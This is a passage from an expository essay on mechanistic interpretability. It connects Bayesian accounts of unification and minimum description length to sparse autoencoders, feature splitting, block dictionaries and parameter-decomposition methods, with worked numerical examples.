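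Myrvold's main example is the planet Mars, which travels once around the zodiac in 1.88 years and appears to move backward every 2.14 years. In a basic version of Ptolemy's astronomy, with the Earth at the center, these two figures are set separately, so neither can be calculated from the other. In Copernicus's system, Mars seems to move backward when the Earth overtakes it. The Earth takes one year to go around the sun, so it overtakes Mars every 1/(1 − 1/1.88) = 2.14 years. $U$ is large because each figure can be calculated from the other.

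Myrvold then proved that unification in this sense is part of the evidence for a hypothesis:

$$I(h,\,e_1\&e_2\mid b)=I(h,e_1\mid b)+I(h,e_2\mid b)+U(e_1,e_2;h\mid b)$$

The left side measures how much the two pieces of evidence together raise the probability of $h$. It equals the support from each piece alone plus the degree of unification, and this does not require assuming in advance that nature is simple.

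Ptolemy's actual system added to the basic one a condition that tied each planet's motion to the sun's. With this condition, the system also links the two figures for Mars, so it gets the same boost from them as Copernicus's system does. Myrvold answers that the strengthened system deserved a much lower probability before the data came in, since nothing in the basic system would lead anyone to expect the condition.

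### The dispute over common origins

Marc Lange objected in 2004 that Myrvold's measure gives credit for the wrong thing. In one of his cases, he compared Einstein's hypothesis that light comes in quanta with the hypothesis that light is not quantized but, by coincidence, always behaves as if it were. Both hypotheses make the phenomena informative about each other, but Lange held that the phenomena support Einstein's more because it explains them. *Unification and Surprise*, by Castellani, Dardashti and Dawid, describes a related case of Lange's, in which someone joins two unrelated theories and the result counts as confirmed by its unity. Jonah Schupbach replied in 2005 that such cases seem to be a problem only to someone who already assumes that unification must confirm by explaining.

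Myrvold (2016), in *On The Evidential Import of Unification*, answered by separating two properties. A hypothesis may make facts informative about each other, which Myrvold calls mutual information unification, or it may trace them to a common origin. In Myrvold's example, two reports of ten coin tosses both read HHHTTHTHHT. One hypothesis is that both reports describe the same ten tosses of a fair coin. A second is that they describe separate tosses of two fair coins. A third adds to the second that the two series happened to match.

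There are 1,024 possible sequences of ten tosses. On both the common-origin hypothesis and the coincidence hypothesis, one report determines the other, so the reports carry 10 bits of information about each other. The evidence therefore raises the probability of both hypotheses by the same factor, 1,024 times the factor for separate tosses. But the coincidence hypothesis started out 1,024 times less probable than separate tosses, so the evidence only makes the two equally probable. If common origin and separate tosses were equally probable at first, common origin ends up 1,024 times more probable than either rival. Myrvold concludes that common origin ends up more probable than coincidence because the coincidence was improbable from the start, and that the common origin itself adds no further support.

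A common origin can also come without mutual information. Suppose one disease causes two symptoms independently of each other, and two other diseases cause one symptom each, with the same probabilities. If a patient has both symptoms, they support "the one disease" and "both of the others" equally, so which is more likely depends on how common the diseases are. A doctor who always preferred the single diagnosis would sometimes be wrong.

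Some philosophers have looked for another way to give common origins a role in Bayesian reasoning. Castellani and colleagues report that Thomas Blanchard would give hypotheses that posit a common origin a higher probability before the evidence arrives. Myrvold doubts that this works in general, because Ptolemy could see how well a sun-centered system would unify the planets and still had reasons, from the physics of the time, to think the Earth did not move. Castellani and colleagues argue that discovering a unified theory can be evidence if scientists had good reason to expect that none existed. This condition matters because conspiracy theorists can always invent a common origin, so finding one is no surprise. In *Putting explanation back into "inference to the best explanation"*, Lange continues to argue against one common way of fitting explanation into a Bayesian framework.

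### Splitting a hypothesis's score

Wojtowicz and DeDeo (2020), in *From Probability to Consilience*, use similar mathematics to account for the qualities people look for in explanations. They split the logarithm of a hypothesis's probability after the evidence, called the log posterior, into four terms. For an explanation $E$ and facts $x_1,\dots,x_n$, leaving out a constant that is the same for all explanations,

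$$\log p(E\mid x)=D+C+T+P$$

The first two terms depend on the observed facts:

$$D=\sum_i \log p(x_i\mid E),\qquad C=\log p(x\mid E)-D$$

$D$, descriptiveness, measures how well the explanation predicts each fact in isolation. $C$, co-explanation, measures how much better it predicts the facts jointly than one by one. $T$ is the sum of the logarithms of the theoretical values, such as simplicity, which do not depend on the observed facts. $P$ is the logarithm of the prior, which covers whatever else the context makes plausible. For two facts, $C$ equals Myrvold's $I$ given the hypothesis, without the subtraction that turns $I$ into $U$.

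In an invented example, researchers train many small models separately. Half of the models continue repeated sentences, and half complete rare surnames. One hypothesis is that a shared mechanism produces both behaviors, though not perfectly reliably, and the rival hypothesis is that the behaviors are independent.

| What one model does | Probability, shared mechanism | Probability, independent | Co-explanation, shared mechanism |
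|---|---|---|---|
| Both behaviors | 0.45 | 0.25 | +0.85 bits |
| Neither behavior | 0.45 | 0.25 | +0.85 bits |
| Sentences only | 0.05 | 0.25 | −2.32 bits |
| Surnames only | 0.05 | 0.25 | −2.32 bits |

Each behavior has probability ½ under both hypotheses, so descriptiveness is −2 bits for both and doesn't distinguish them. If a model shows both behaviors, the shared mechanism scores log₂(0.45/0.25), or about 0.85 bits, on co-explanation, and the rival scores 0. This multiplies the odds of the shared mechanism over its rival by about 1.8, which is weak evidence, but the evidence accumulates across models. If nine of ten models show both behaviors or neither, and the tenth shows only one, the total is 9 × 0.85 − 2.32, or about 5.3 bits, which favors the shared mechanism by about 40 to 1.

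Myrvold's $U$ is smaller for the same observation. If these are the only two hypotheses and they start out equally probable, the background probability of seeing both behaviors is 0.35, so the behaviors already carry log₂(0.35/0.25), or about 0.49 bits, of information about each other. The shared mechanism adds only the remaining 0.36 bits. By Myrvold's theorem, this equals the support the mechanism receives from the two behaviors, which raise its probability from 0.5 to 0.64.

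### Whose expectation?

Wojtowicz and DeDeo reserve "unification" for the co-explanation expected before seeing any data, if the explanation is true. In the table, this is the average co-explanation weighted by the shared-mechanism probabilities, 0.9 × 0.85 − 0.1 × 2.32, or about 0.53 bits. For two facts, unification is their mutual information under the explanation, which is never negative. It depends only on the explanation, so a false explanation can have high unification.

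*Evaluating Explanations*, by Ayonrinde and Jaburi, adopts these definitions for interpretability, but its formula for the average doesn't match its prose. The prose describes an expectation conditional on the explanation being true, as in Wojtowicz and DeDeo, while the formula averages over the set of possible observations without stating how probable each one is. If all four rows of the table are equally likely, the shared mechanism's average is −0.74 bits instead of +0.53. If researchers use the frequencies they find in real models, the average is positive only when the two behaviors agree in more than about 73% of the models. Averaging over observed frequencies is a useful test of an explanation against data, but it measures something different from the conditional expectation, so researchers who report a unification score need to state which average they took.

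### What the scores miss

Co-explanation depends on how researchers divide the facts, a problem similar to Friedman's trouble saying what counts as one law. Wojtowicz and DeDeo note that if doctors recorded temperature minus blood oxygenation in place of one of the two, an explanation could lose co-explanation and gain the same amount of descriptiveness. The same thing happens with the two behaviors if researchers record whether a model continues repeated sentences and whether its two behaviors agree. These records contain the same information as before, but under the shared mechanism the two facts are independent, with probabilities 0.5 and 0.9, so the co-explanation for a model with both behaviors falls from 0.85 bits to zero. The total log-likelihood is −1.15 bits either way.

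The scores also do not distinguish causes from correlates. Suppose some of the models contain a neuron that responds to repeated text, and the two behaviors tend to occur in those models, but ablating the neuron changes neither behavior. The hypothesis that both behaviors accompany this neuron can assign the same four probabilities as the hypothesis that the same heads produce both. It then gets the same 0.85 bits of co-explanation and 0.53 bits of expected unification.

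A low prior solved this problem for the coins, but it does not always do so. The bare claim that the two behaviors occur with the probabilities in the table involves no unlikely coincidence. It follows from the shared-mechanism hypothesis, so it can never be less probable than that hypothesis, whatever the evidence. Ranking explanations by probability alone would therefore never put the mechanism above the bare regularity. Myrvold can accept this because the measure concerns evidence, not explanation. Wojtowicz and DeDeo do aim to capture explanatory quality. They allow a preference for causal mechanisms among the values that do not depend on the data, but that preference then comes from outside the calculation.

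An explanation that predicts every fact with certainty has no co-explanation, because knowing one fact cannot improve a prediction that is already certain. For the network that sorted 1,000 sentences by language, the table of answers, the spacing rule and the letter rule each assign probability 1 to every label given its sentence, so all three have perfect descriptiveness and zero co-explanation. Only the theoretical values and the prior can distinguish them. One theoretical value is simplicity, which Wojtowicz and DeDeo allow to mean several things, including the number of parameters in an explanation and the number of words needed to communicate it.

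## The shortest description of a network's activations

If we measure both the number of patterns and their stringency in bits, we can settle Kitcher's trade-off between them by adding. This is the idea behind the minimum description length (MDL) principle, which tells people to choose the hypothesis $H$ that gives the smallest total for the data $X$:

$$L(H)+L(X\mid H)$$

$L(H)$ is the number of bits it takes to state the hypothesis, and $L(X\mid H)$ is the number it takes to state the data to someone who already knows the hypothesis. A message that states the hypothesis and then the data this way is a two-part code.

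The bent coin that lands heads seven times in eight shows the trade-off. Stating the coin's bias takes, say, 10 bits, and a code suited to that bias then needs about 540 bits for 1,000 tosses. The total of 550 bits is shorter than the 1,000 bits of a plain record. For 16 tosses, the suited code saves only about 7 bits, less than the 10 needed to state the bias, so the plain record is shorter. Schurz and Lambert's score has a similar threshold, but someone has to assign its weights, whereas here the weights are message lengths.

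*Understanding as Compression* (Wilkenfeld, 2019) bases a philosophical account of understanding on two-part codes. On this account, one person understands a subject better than another to the extent that they can generate more of the information useful in the context from an accurate and shorter description. Wilkenfeld's example is a fellow student who memorized an entire logic proof for an exam and would have been lost after forgetting a single step. A logician remembers the strategy and a few rules, and rebuilds the rest.

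Wilkenfeld says that not all compression improves understanding. Someone who notices a run of similar symbols in the proof, invents a quick rule for the run and memorizes everything else has compressed the proof without understanding it any better. Wilkenfeld requires that a person could use the compression to reconstruct the information. This rules out the zip file, but it leaves open which compressions people can use, and anyone who applies MDL to a network has to settle that question.

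### An SAE as a code

Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, proposed treating a sparse autoencoder as a way to send activations. The sender transmits only the active entries, and the receiver uses the decoder to rebuild a close copy of the activation. In the terms of a two-part code, the decoder is the hypothesis, and the lists of active entries are the data encoded with it. The sender transmits the decoder only once, so over enough activations it adds few bits per token, and Ayonrinde and colleagues leave it out of their count.

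In Kitcher's terms, the dictionary corresponds to the few patterns, and the active entries with their strengths correspond to the filled blanks. The parallel is loose, because each of Kitcher's patterns ends in a conclusion, whereas a dictionary entry contributes one term to a sum, and a dictionary with tens of thousands of entries is hardly "few" patterns. But description length provides a common unit for trade-offs, which Kitcher lacked. With a larger dictionary, each entry takes more bits to name, but each activation may need fewer entries, and both effects can be measured in bits.

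Minimizing L0, the number of active entries, does not balance sparsity against dictionary size. It favors enlarging the dictionary until every activation has its own entry and L0 is 1. In *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries Theory for Interpreting SAE Representations*, Dorrell (2026) proved a related result for the standard training objective, which penalizes the total strength of the active entries. As the dictionary widens, the best solution keeps refining its categories until each direction in which the data lie has its own entry.

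### Reading entries one at a time

Ayonrinde and colleagues add a requirement that they call independent additivity. An explanation $e$ of the entries $z_1,\dots,z_D$ satisfies it if

$$e(z_1,\dots,z_D)=\sum_i e_i(z_i)$$

The explanation of all the entries together is the sum of the explanations of the individual entries. For activations, "sum" means adding vectors, so any SAE with the linear decoder described earlier meets this condition. For descriptions in English, it means something like stringing adjectives together.

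They require this because researchers usually interpret a dictionary entry by looking at the inputs that activate it most, without checking which other entries were active. A dictionary of 25,000 entries has about 312 million pairs. If the meaning of an entry depended on which others were active with it, nobody could learn the dictionary, since people can only keep a few concepts in mind at once.

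Without the requirement of independent additivity, MDL would select the input text as the best description of a network's activations, even though the text explains nothing about them. Anyone who has GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, can recompute all of its activations exactly from the text. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so the text takes at most 15.6 bits per token, and no SAE comes near that. Independent additivity excludes the text because what one token contributes to an activation depends on the other tokens. It also excludes powerful nonlinear autoencoders, which might compress activations further than an SAE but would leave the entries entangled. So brevity matters less in this account than its name suggests, because most of what makes the chosen description readable comes from the restriction on which descriptions are allowed.

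Independent additivity also determines how to count the bits. If people read the entries separately, the sender should encode them separately, and the total description length is the sum of the entropies of the individual entries.

### The count for GPT-2

There is a simpler upper limit that doesn't require knowing how often each entry is active. For each active entry, the sender has to say which one it is, which takes $\log_2 D$ bits for a dictionary of size $D$, and how strong it is, which takes $B$ bits:

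$$\text{bits per token}\le L_0\,(B+\log_2 D)$$

*Interpretability as Compression* applies this to a public SAE for one layer of GPT-2, with an L0 of 65 and a dictionary of 25,000 entries. Each strength gets 7 bits, eight-bit precision without the sign bit, because SAE strengths are never negative. The comparison includes two extremes. One sends the activation's 768 numbers directly. The other uses a dictionary with one entry for every possible 128-token input, so that only one entry is active each time.

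| What the sender transmits for each token | Calculation | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| The raw activation | 768 × 7 | 5,376 |
| 65 active entries out of 25,000 | 65 × (7 + 14.6) | 1,405 |
| One entry out of 50,257¹²⁸ | 1 × (7 + 128 × 15.6) | 2,006 |

The paper gives 13,993 bits for the last row, which does not follow from its own formula. A reader of an earlier version on a web forum got 1,999 and asked about the difference. The authors replied that they had multiplied 1,999 by the 7 bits of a strength, and pointed out that even 1,999 is more than 1,405. But the formula adds the 7 bits, since there is only one strength to send. The updated paper still gives 13,993.

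The SAE still has the shortest description of the three, but its advantage over the one-entry dictionary falls from a factor of ten to about 1.4. The two extremes also switch order, with one entry per input now much shorter than the raw activation. Even this comparison favors the SAE a little, as Ayonrinde and colleagues acknowledge, because the SAE captures only 93% of the variance in the activations while the other two are essentially exact. On the other hand, raw activations can be negative, so they should get an eighth bit at the same precision, which would bring them to 6,144 bits.

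The limit is also loose because it includes bits for the order in which the sender lists the 65 entries, although that order carries no information. Counting the possible sets of 65 instead reduces the total from 1,405 bits to about 1,100.

The formula can be used to decide when a bigger dictionary gives a shorter description. Doubling the dictionary adds one bit to the name of each active entry. Starting from 65 active entries out of 25,000, doubling shortens the description only if the number of active entries (L0) falls to 62 or lower.

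### Looking for the right number of features

The idea of using information to choose a dictionary is slightly older. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — May 2023*, Trenton Bricken and colleagues admitted that they did not really know what a feature was, and suggested defining features as the simplest factorization of the activations. They wrote the activations as a sparse code times a dictionary and measured the information in both.

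Anthropic's researchers ran their test on synthetic data, so they knew the right answer. They generated sparse vectors, projected them at random into 32 dimensions, and tried to recover the original structure with dictionaries of various sizes. When they plotted reconstruction error against total information, the curve "bounced" at the dictionary size that matched the true number of factors. They thought similar bounces in real data would be significant evidence that there are real features to find.

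Ayonrinde and colleagues looked for one in MNIST, a standard collection of images of handwritten digits. They trained SAEs with different widths and levels of sparsity, and compared those that reached the same mean squared error on held-out images, 0.0150. They then rounded the strengths to about 5 bits, which changed the error by only about 0.0001, and calculated each SAE's description length from the entropies of its entries. The results fell into three regimes:

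- Narrow dictionaries with many active entries had long descriptions, mostly because of the strengths. Their entries looked like small fragments of digits, or like the dense, overlapping patterns that older statistical methods produce.
- Very wide dictionaries with few active entries also had long descriptions, because it takes many bits to say which entries are active. Their entries looked close to whole digits, as if the SAE had memorized examples.
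- The shortest description lay in between. Its entries looked like longish pen strokes that several digits could share.

The strokes are the kind of feature Kitcher would want, since each one helps to account for many images. But I would not read much into the minimum. As the dictionary grows, one part of the description length falls and another rises, so the total will often have a minimum whether or not the data contain real features. The minimum in the synthetic experiment was informative because it fell at the known number of features, but nobody knows the true number for handwritten digits. The digits experiment also tested the method on images rather than a network's activations, and the case for the strokes is that they look sensible.

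This method also requires training many SAEs to pick one. Zhao, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Probabilistic Framework for Dictionary Learning with Parsimonious Activation*, build the preference for short descriptions into training. Their objective has the usual penalties on error and on the size of the coefficients, plus a penalty on the largest coefficient that each dictionary entry receives, which pushes rarely needed entries out of use. On small patches of photographs, the extra penalty lowered the error from 0.112 to 0.099, and the method used fewer than a tenth of the 128 entries. Zhao and colleagues interpret the new penalty as the length of the hypothesis and the rest as the length of the data. *On the Sparsity-Storage-Accuracy Tradeoff in Parsimoniously Activated Dictionary Learning* (2026) interprets the same objective in terms of code lengths for the error, the coefficients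 and the entries. These interpretations hold only up to constants and under assumed probability distributions, so they are less exact than a count of bits.

### Feature splitting

When researchers train a larger SAE on the same activations, a broad entry often splits into several narrower ones, which is called feature splitting. Sometimes this is an improvement, as when an entry for mathematical terminology in one small model split into separate entries for topics such as quantifiers and category theory. But in another case, the SAE learned dozens of entries that all stood for the letter P in different contexts.

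Ayonrinde and colleagues examined the simplest case, in which an SAE represents two properties that may occur together. Say these are "written in French" and "about wine", and each is present 10% of the time. The SAE can have one entry for each property and activate both on French texts about wine. Or it can have three entries, for French only, wine only, and both, with at most one active at a time. The reconstruction is the same either way.

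If the properties are independent, they occur together 1% of the time. The two entries take 2 × 0.469, or 0.94, bits per token. The split version has two entries that are each active 9% of the time, at 0.436 bits each, and one that is active 1% of the time, at 0.081 bits, for a total of 0.95 bits per token.

| How often both are present | Bits, two entries | Bits, three entries | L0, two entries | L0, three entries |
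|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (independent) | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.19 |
| 8% | 0.94 | 0.69 | 0.20 | 0.12 |

L0 favors splitting in both rows, and would do so for any pair of properties that ever occur together. At these frequencies, description length favors splitting only when the properties occur together more than about 2.5% of the time. This is an improvement because it gives a reason not to create entries for chance combinations. But description length can still favor splitting, depending on how often the properties occur together in the texts the researchers happened to use. If they ran the same network on wine reviews from French newspapers, they could get a different best dictionary.

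Splitting is also weak evidence about how the network itself organizes its concepts. In Dorrell's main example, a small SAE has one entry for base64, a way of writing arbitrary data as text, and a larger SAE has separate entries for digits in base64, letters in base64 and so on. This split doesn't mean that the network lacks a general concept of base64. Dorrell showed that, whatever the network does, the training objective rules out the natural hierarchy of a general base64 entry alongside the specific ones, because in an optimal dictionary no entry is active only when another one is.

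A simple case shows why. Suppose the entries for "base64" and "digit in base64" have perpendicular directions of length one and are both active with strength 1. Together they add 2 to the sparsity penalty. A single entry pointing along their sum gives the same reconstruction with strength √2, which adds only about 1.41. Training therefore favors switching off "base64" whenever "digit in base64" is active, so the "base64" entry no longer activates on all base64 text.

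### Merging

Dictionaries can also make the opposite mistake of giving one entry to several concepts. Mencattini, Montagna and Locatello (2026) study this in *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* using rate-distortion theory, the branch of information theory about how few bits a message needs when some error is acceptable. They use L0 as a stand-in for the number of bits. In their basic setting, each concept is either on or off, the concepts' directions are perpendicular, and an activation is the sum of the directions of the concepts that are on.

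An SAE might have three concepts to represent but only two dictionary entries, both of which may be active. It could represent wine and a third concept and ignore French, or it could keep the third concept and use a single entry for French and wine together. Mencattini and colleagues calculate that merging gives the smaller error when wine occurs more often with French than without it. In the example above, wine occurs with French 8% of the time and without it only 2% of the time, so merging gives the smaller error. If the properties were independent, the figures would be 1% and 9%, and ignoring French would give the smaller error.

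Mencattini and colleagues prove more generally that demanding one concept per entry can never reduce the L0 or error an SAE must accept, and strictly raises one of them whenever the best SAE mixes concepts. When they trained SAEs on synthetic data with 20 concepts in six dimensions, penalizing mixed entries did raise L0 or error. These results count against the hope that a short, accurate description will also be interpretable. Assuming that concepts are perpendicular and either on or off is a large simplification, as they say, but the general result does not depend on it.

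They then used the result to check nine measures that researchers use as stand-ins for interpretability, on SAEs for Google's Gemma model. They reasoned that if one SAE is at least as good as another on both L0 and error, its entries should be more mixed. None of the nine measures clearly followed this pattern. AutoInterp, which uses a language model as a judge, gave the opposite ranking in 89% of the comparisons. They conclude that the measures are unreliable. I think that is premature, because the theorem is about the best SAE achievable within given limits. An SAE that is worse on both L0 and error may have trained badly, in which case its entries need not be any purer.

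### Trees and blocks

Part of the trouble comes from treating every entry as an isolated on-off switch. Ayonrinde and colleagues suggest arranging entries in a tree, in which the sender mentions a child entry only if its parent is active. Their example is "animal" and "bird". Say 10% of tokens concern animals, and half of those concern birds. There are three ways to encode this:

- A dictionary with "bird" and "other animal", which are never active together, costs 0.573 bits.
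- A dictionary with "animal" and "bird", encoded separately, costs 0.755 bits.
- The same two entries in a tree cost 0.569 bits. "Animal" takes 0.469, and one time in ten the sender uses one more bit to say whether it is a bird.

Ayonrinde and colleagues note that the tree always gives a shorter description than the split dictionary, but for rare concepts like these the difference is negligible. The tree is useful because it lets a dictionary keep the general concept "animal" without the extra 0.18 bits. L0 is 0.15 for the tree and 0.10 for the split dictionary, so it again favors the longer description. The tree also satisfies a weaker form of independent additivity, because people can read each tree on its own. However, the encoder and decoder have to be built with the same tree, so someone has to find out which concepts contain which.

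Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, tested a similar idea on the activations of DINOv3, a large vision model. They grouped the dictionary's directions into blocks that switch on and off together. An active block can contribute any combination of its directions, so it picks out a small region of activation space instead of a single line. Grouping also reduces the number of bits needed to name the active parts. Naming 60 active directions out of 24,000 takes about 600 bits, while naming 20 active blocks of three directions out of 8,000 blocks takes about 200. The sender must also transmit 60 strengths in either case.

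Fel and colleagues include four things in the description length: which blocks are active, the strengths inside them, the remaining error, and the dictionary, whose length is divided among all the tokens. Description length let them determine how large the blocks should be, which they could not do from reconstruction alone because larger blocks always reconstruct better. Blocks of two to four dimensions gave the shortest descriptions, and blocks beat an ordinary SAE at every dictionary size and sparsity level they tried. When they allowed blocks of up to 16 dimensions, the blocks still used only about three on average.

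A result from InceptionV1, another vision model, connects this to feature splitting. Earlier researchers had found neurons that each respond to curves at a narrow range of angles, and an SAE had divided the angles more finely. A single block covered all the angles, with each angle represented as a position inside the block. This suggests that the many curve entries came from forcing one continuous quantity into separate directions. Fel and colleagues also tested their method on synthetic data with known structure, where blocks recovered 93% to 97% of the variance in each component and a standard SAE recovered about 53%. The synthetic data was built to match the assumptions behind blocks, so this test shows that the method works when those assumptions hold. The DINOv3 result is the stronger evidence that they roughly hold in a real network.

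### What the number measures

A description length depends on choices that the network does not settle, such as precision. The GPT-2 comparison assumes 7 bits for each strength. At 16 bits, the SAE description takes about 1,990 bits, almost as many as the 2,015 for the dictionary with one entry per possible input. At 32 bits, the SAE description takes about 3,030 bits, and the absurd dictionary gives a shorter one of 2,031. For this reason, the procedure of Ayonrinde and colleagues finds the lowest precision that the error tolerance allows.

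The tolerance also has to be chosen. Fel and colleagues set it by degrading DINOv3's activations and checking when simple classifiers trained on them started to fail. Image classification was unaffected until the activations retained only about 80% of their variance, but depth estimation needed about 90%. A reader of the forum version of *Interpretability as Compression* asked whether one SAE might be better at a coarse tolerance and another at a fine one. The authors expected so, at least when every strength gets the same precision, but had not tested it carefully.

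Description length also depends on the format of the code. Blocks give shorter descriptions than single directions, and some other format may do better than blocks. The shortest description is only the shortest within some family of models. Dooms, Wiggins and colleagues (2026), in *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds*, argue that MDL needs a family whose own length is well defined without reference to the data. They propose entries that respond to quadratic functions of the activation, which can pick out curved regions and which people can analyze from the weights alone. Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, include description length in a more general mathematical framework for explanations that are faithful to the original computation.

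Finally, *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) distinguishes two compression problems. A layer of the network compresses its input, and errors matter as far as they harm the network's performance on its task. An SAE compresses the layer's activations, and errors matter as far as they change those activations. Ayonrinde and colleagues allow the tolerance for error to be set by how much the model's predictions worsen when the SAE's copy replaces the real activation, which brings the two problems closer. But the tolerance is usually set on the error in the activation itself, so the code has to describe whatever makes the activations vary. The network that sorted sentences by language encoded the space before the final punctuation mark, so a faithful dictionary of its activations would use bits to record the spacing, even though ablating that information changed none of the labels.

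## The shortest description of a network's parameters

Some researchers who accept compression as the standard think activations are the wrong thing to compress. Activations are the results of a computation, and the weights (parameters) determine how the network computes each layer's activations from the previous layer's. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) therefore looks for the shortest description of the weights that a network needs for each input.

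Researchers treat all the weights as one long vector and try to write it as a sum of simpler vectors called parameter components. Any sum of components is also a set of weights for the same architecture, so they can load it into the network and run it. The network computes nothing when every weight is zero and everything when it has its full set of weights, and candidates for single mechanisms lie somewhere between. A component can include weights from many neurons, several attention heads or more than one layer, which is useful because training often spreads one mechanism across them.

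### Three demands on the parts

The earlier example of three features in a layer with two numbers shows what a good decomposition looks like. A small network can store the features with a matrix whose columns are the three arrows, then recover them by measuring along each arrow and setting negative results to zero. The natural decomposition gives each feature its own part:

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&-0.5&-0.5\\0&0.87&-0.87\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1&0&0\\0&0&0\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}0&-0.5&0\\0&0.87&0\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}0&0&-0.5\\0&0&-0.87\end{pmatrix}$$

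If only one feature is present, removing the parts of the matrix for the other two features, wholly or partly and in any combination, does not change the output. Singular value decomposition, a standard way to factor a matrix, could not find all three parts, because it gives at most two for a matrix with two rows.

Larger networks have no such obvious parts. The method of Braun and colleagues, attribution-based parameter decomposition, starts from arbitrary components $P_1,\dots,P_C$ and adjusts them to reduce three losses:

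- The components must sum to the network's weights $\theta^*$, which Braun and colleagues call faithfulness: $\mathcal{L}_{\text{faithfulness}}=\sum_i\big(\theta^*_i-\sum_c P_{c,i}\big)^2$.
- A few components must be enough for any one input $x$ (minimality). The method estimates how much each component affects the output, keeps those with the largest estimates, and compares the result with the original output: $\mathcal{L}_{\text{minimality}}=D\big(f(x\mid\theta^*),\,f(x\mid\sum_c s_c(x)P_c)\big)$. Here $s_c(x)$ is 1 for the components it keeps and 0 for the rest, and $D$ measures the difference between two outputs.
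- Each component in use must be simple. The ideal measure is its rank, the number of independent directions in which its matrices act. Rank changes only in whole steps, which gradual training cannot follow, so the loss uses the strengths $\lambda$ of those directions instead: $\mathcal{L}_{\text{simplicity}}=\sum_c s_c(x)\sum_{l,m}|\lambda_{c,l,m}|^p$, where $l$ runs over layers, $m$ over directions, and $p$ is below 1.

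Braun and colleagues derive the demands for few and simple components from a description length:

$$L(x)=\sum_c s_c(x)\Big(\log_2 C+\alpha\sum_l \mathrm{rank}(P_{c,l})\Big)$$

Naming one of $C$ components takes $\log_2 C$ bits, and each unit of rank takes another $\alpha$ bits. Suppose there are 1,024 components, $\alpha$ is 7, and two rank-one components are always active together. Listing them separately takes 2 × (10 + 7) = 34 bits, while merging them into one rank-two component takes 10 + 14 = 24. At $\alpha=0$, merging always shortens the description, so the best decomposition is the whole network as a single component. At very high values of $\alpha$, every component has rank one. Researchers therefore choose the level of detail when they set $\alpha$, much as they do when they set the error tolerance for an SAE.

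### Toy networks with known answers

Braun and colleagues tested the method on three small networks for which they knew in advance what the parts should be. One stores five features in two numbers, like the example above, and a larger version stores 40 features in ten. In both, the method found one component per feature, each pointing in almost exactly the same direction as the true column of the matrix (average cosine similarity 0.998 and 0.996, where 1 is perfect). But the components were only 89% and 94% as long as the true columns.

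Another network computes 100 functions with only 50 neurons, so the functions have to share neurons. The method still recovered components that each compute one function. Braun and colleagues then removed half of the components at random, always keeping the ones the current input needed. The error usually rose only slightly, but some components also computed part of a second function, and removing those increased the error more whenever that second function was in use.

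The last network spreads the same 100 functions over two layers of 25 neurons each. The method found components that span both layers, which a dictionary trained on one layer's activations could not find. More components combined two functions than in the one-layer network.

These results show that the method can find parts that conventional matrix factoring misses. They are weaker evidence about language models, because the researchers built each task from separate functions, and a real network may not divide so cleanly. The method was impractical for larger networks because each component can take as much memory as the whole network, and small changes in the training settings often ruined the result. Braun and colleagues estimated a component's effect from gradients, which measure how the output responds to tiny changes. Gradients can miss a large effect when an attention head already puts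 nearly all its weight on one token, since a tiny change then makes almost no difference.

### Random ablation

Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey addressed these problems later in 2025 with stochastic parameter decomposition. It splits each weight matrix into rank-one pieces called subcomponents:

$$W\approx\sum_c u_c v_c^\top$$

A subcomponent measures how far the incoming activation extends along one direction, $v_c$, and adds that multiple of another direction, $u_c$, to the output. A matrix that connects an activation of 768 numbers to 3,072 neurons has about 2.4 million weights, but one of its subcomponents can be stored as 3,840 numbers, 768 for $v_c$ and 3,072 for $u_c$.

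In place of gradient estimates, the method trains a separate network to predict each subcomponent's causal importance $g$ on each input, a number from 0 to 1. During training, the method multiplies each subcomponent by a mask

$$m=g+(1-g)\,r$$

where $r$ is a random number between 0 and 1. A subcomponent with importance 1 always stays on in full. One with importance 0 may be on, off or anywhere between, and the network's output still has to stay close to the original. Training lowers the importances as far as this allows.

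The demand is stricter than requiring the output to stay the same when all the unimportant subcomponents are removed together. If two subcomponents have effects on the output that cancel, removing both leaves the output unchanged but removing only one changes it, so both count as important. The stricter demand also excludes a decomposition that merely memorizes an answer for each training example.

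Christensen and Smith (2025), in *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*, tried the method on a network with two layers and one attention head per layer, trained to perform induction. In each head, the query and key matrices determine which tokens the head attends to, and the value matrix determines what it copies. The decomposition used one subcomponent each for five of these six matrices, and these were active mostly at the positions where the two-step induction mechanism needs them. It used eleven for the second head's value matrix, with about five active at a time. Christensen and Smith think one direction is not enough there because the head has to transmit which of 128 tokens it found. The result traces the heads' behavior to their weights, which the evidence for the induction template in large models did not do, but this network was trained only on induction.

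They also decomposed GPT-2 using only two sentences, one saying that Kobe Bryant plays basketball and the other that Tiger Woods plays golf. Suppressing one or two directions in the first layer sharply lowered the probability of the right sport for one athlete and hardly affected the other. With so little text, though, most subcomponents are inactive, and training can write new computations into them that the original network never performed. Christensen and Smith countered this by replacing only a random selection of layers at a time.

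### Adversarial ablation

Random masks can also miss the combinations that do the most harm. For example, if 50 supposedly unimportant subcomponents each raise a token's score by 1 and another 50 each lower it by 1, their effects cancel. Random masks typically shift the score by about 3, but a mask that keeps all the subcomponents that raise the score and removes all those that lower it shifts the score by 50.

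Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) found in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* that this happens in practice. When they trained with random masks alone, a deliberate search could find masks that made the output worse than random. Their method, adversarial parameter decomposition, runs such a search during training and adjusts the subcomponents to withstand the masks it finds.

The other main change penalizes subcomponents that are needed on many inputs. Two unrelated mechanisms sometimes fit inside one rank-one matrix, and a penalty on the number of active subcomponents does not favor separating them. The new penalty is larger for one subcomponent needed on half of all inputs than for two subcomponents, each needed on a quarter, combined. Bushnaq and colleagues justify it by description length, arguing that an error in a frequently needed subcomponent does more total damage, so its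 weights must be specified more precisely.

They applied the method to a language model with four layers and 67 million weights. They decomposed its 24 attention and neuron matrices, but not the matrices that convert tokens to activations and back. The method could use up to 38,912 subcomponents but used only about 10,000, of which an average of 205 were causally important at each token. The table gives the model's loss with different sets of subcomponents switched on, and how far into training the original model reached the same loss.

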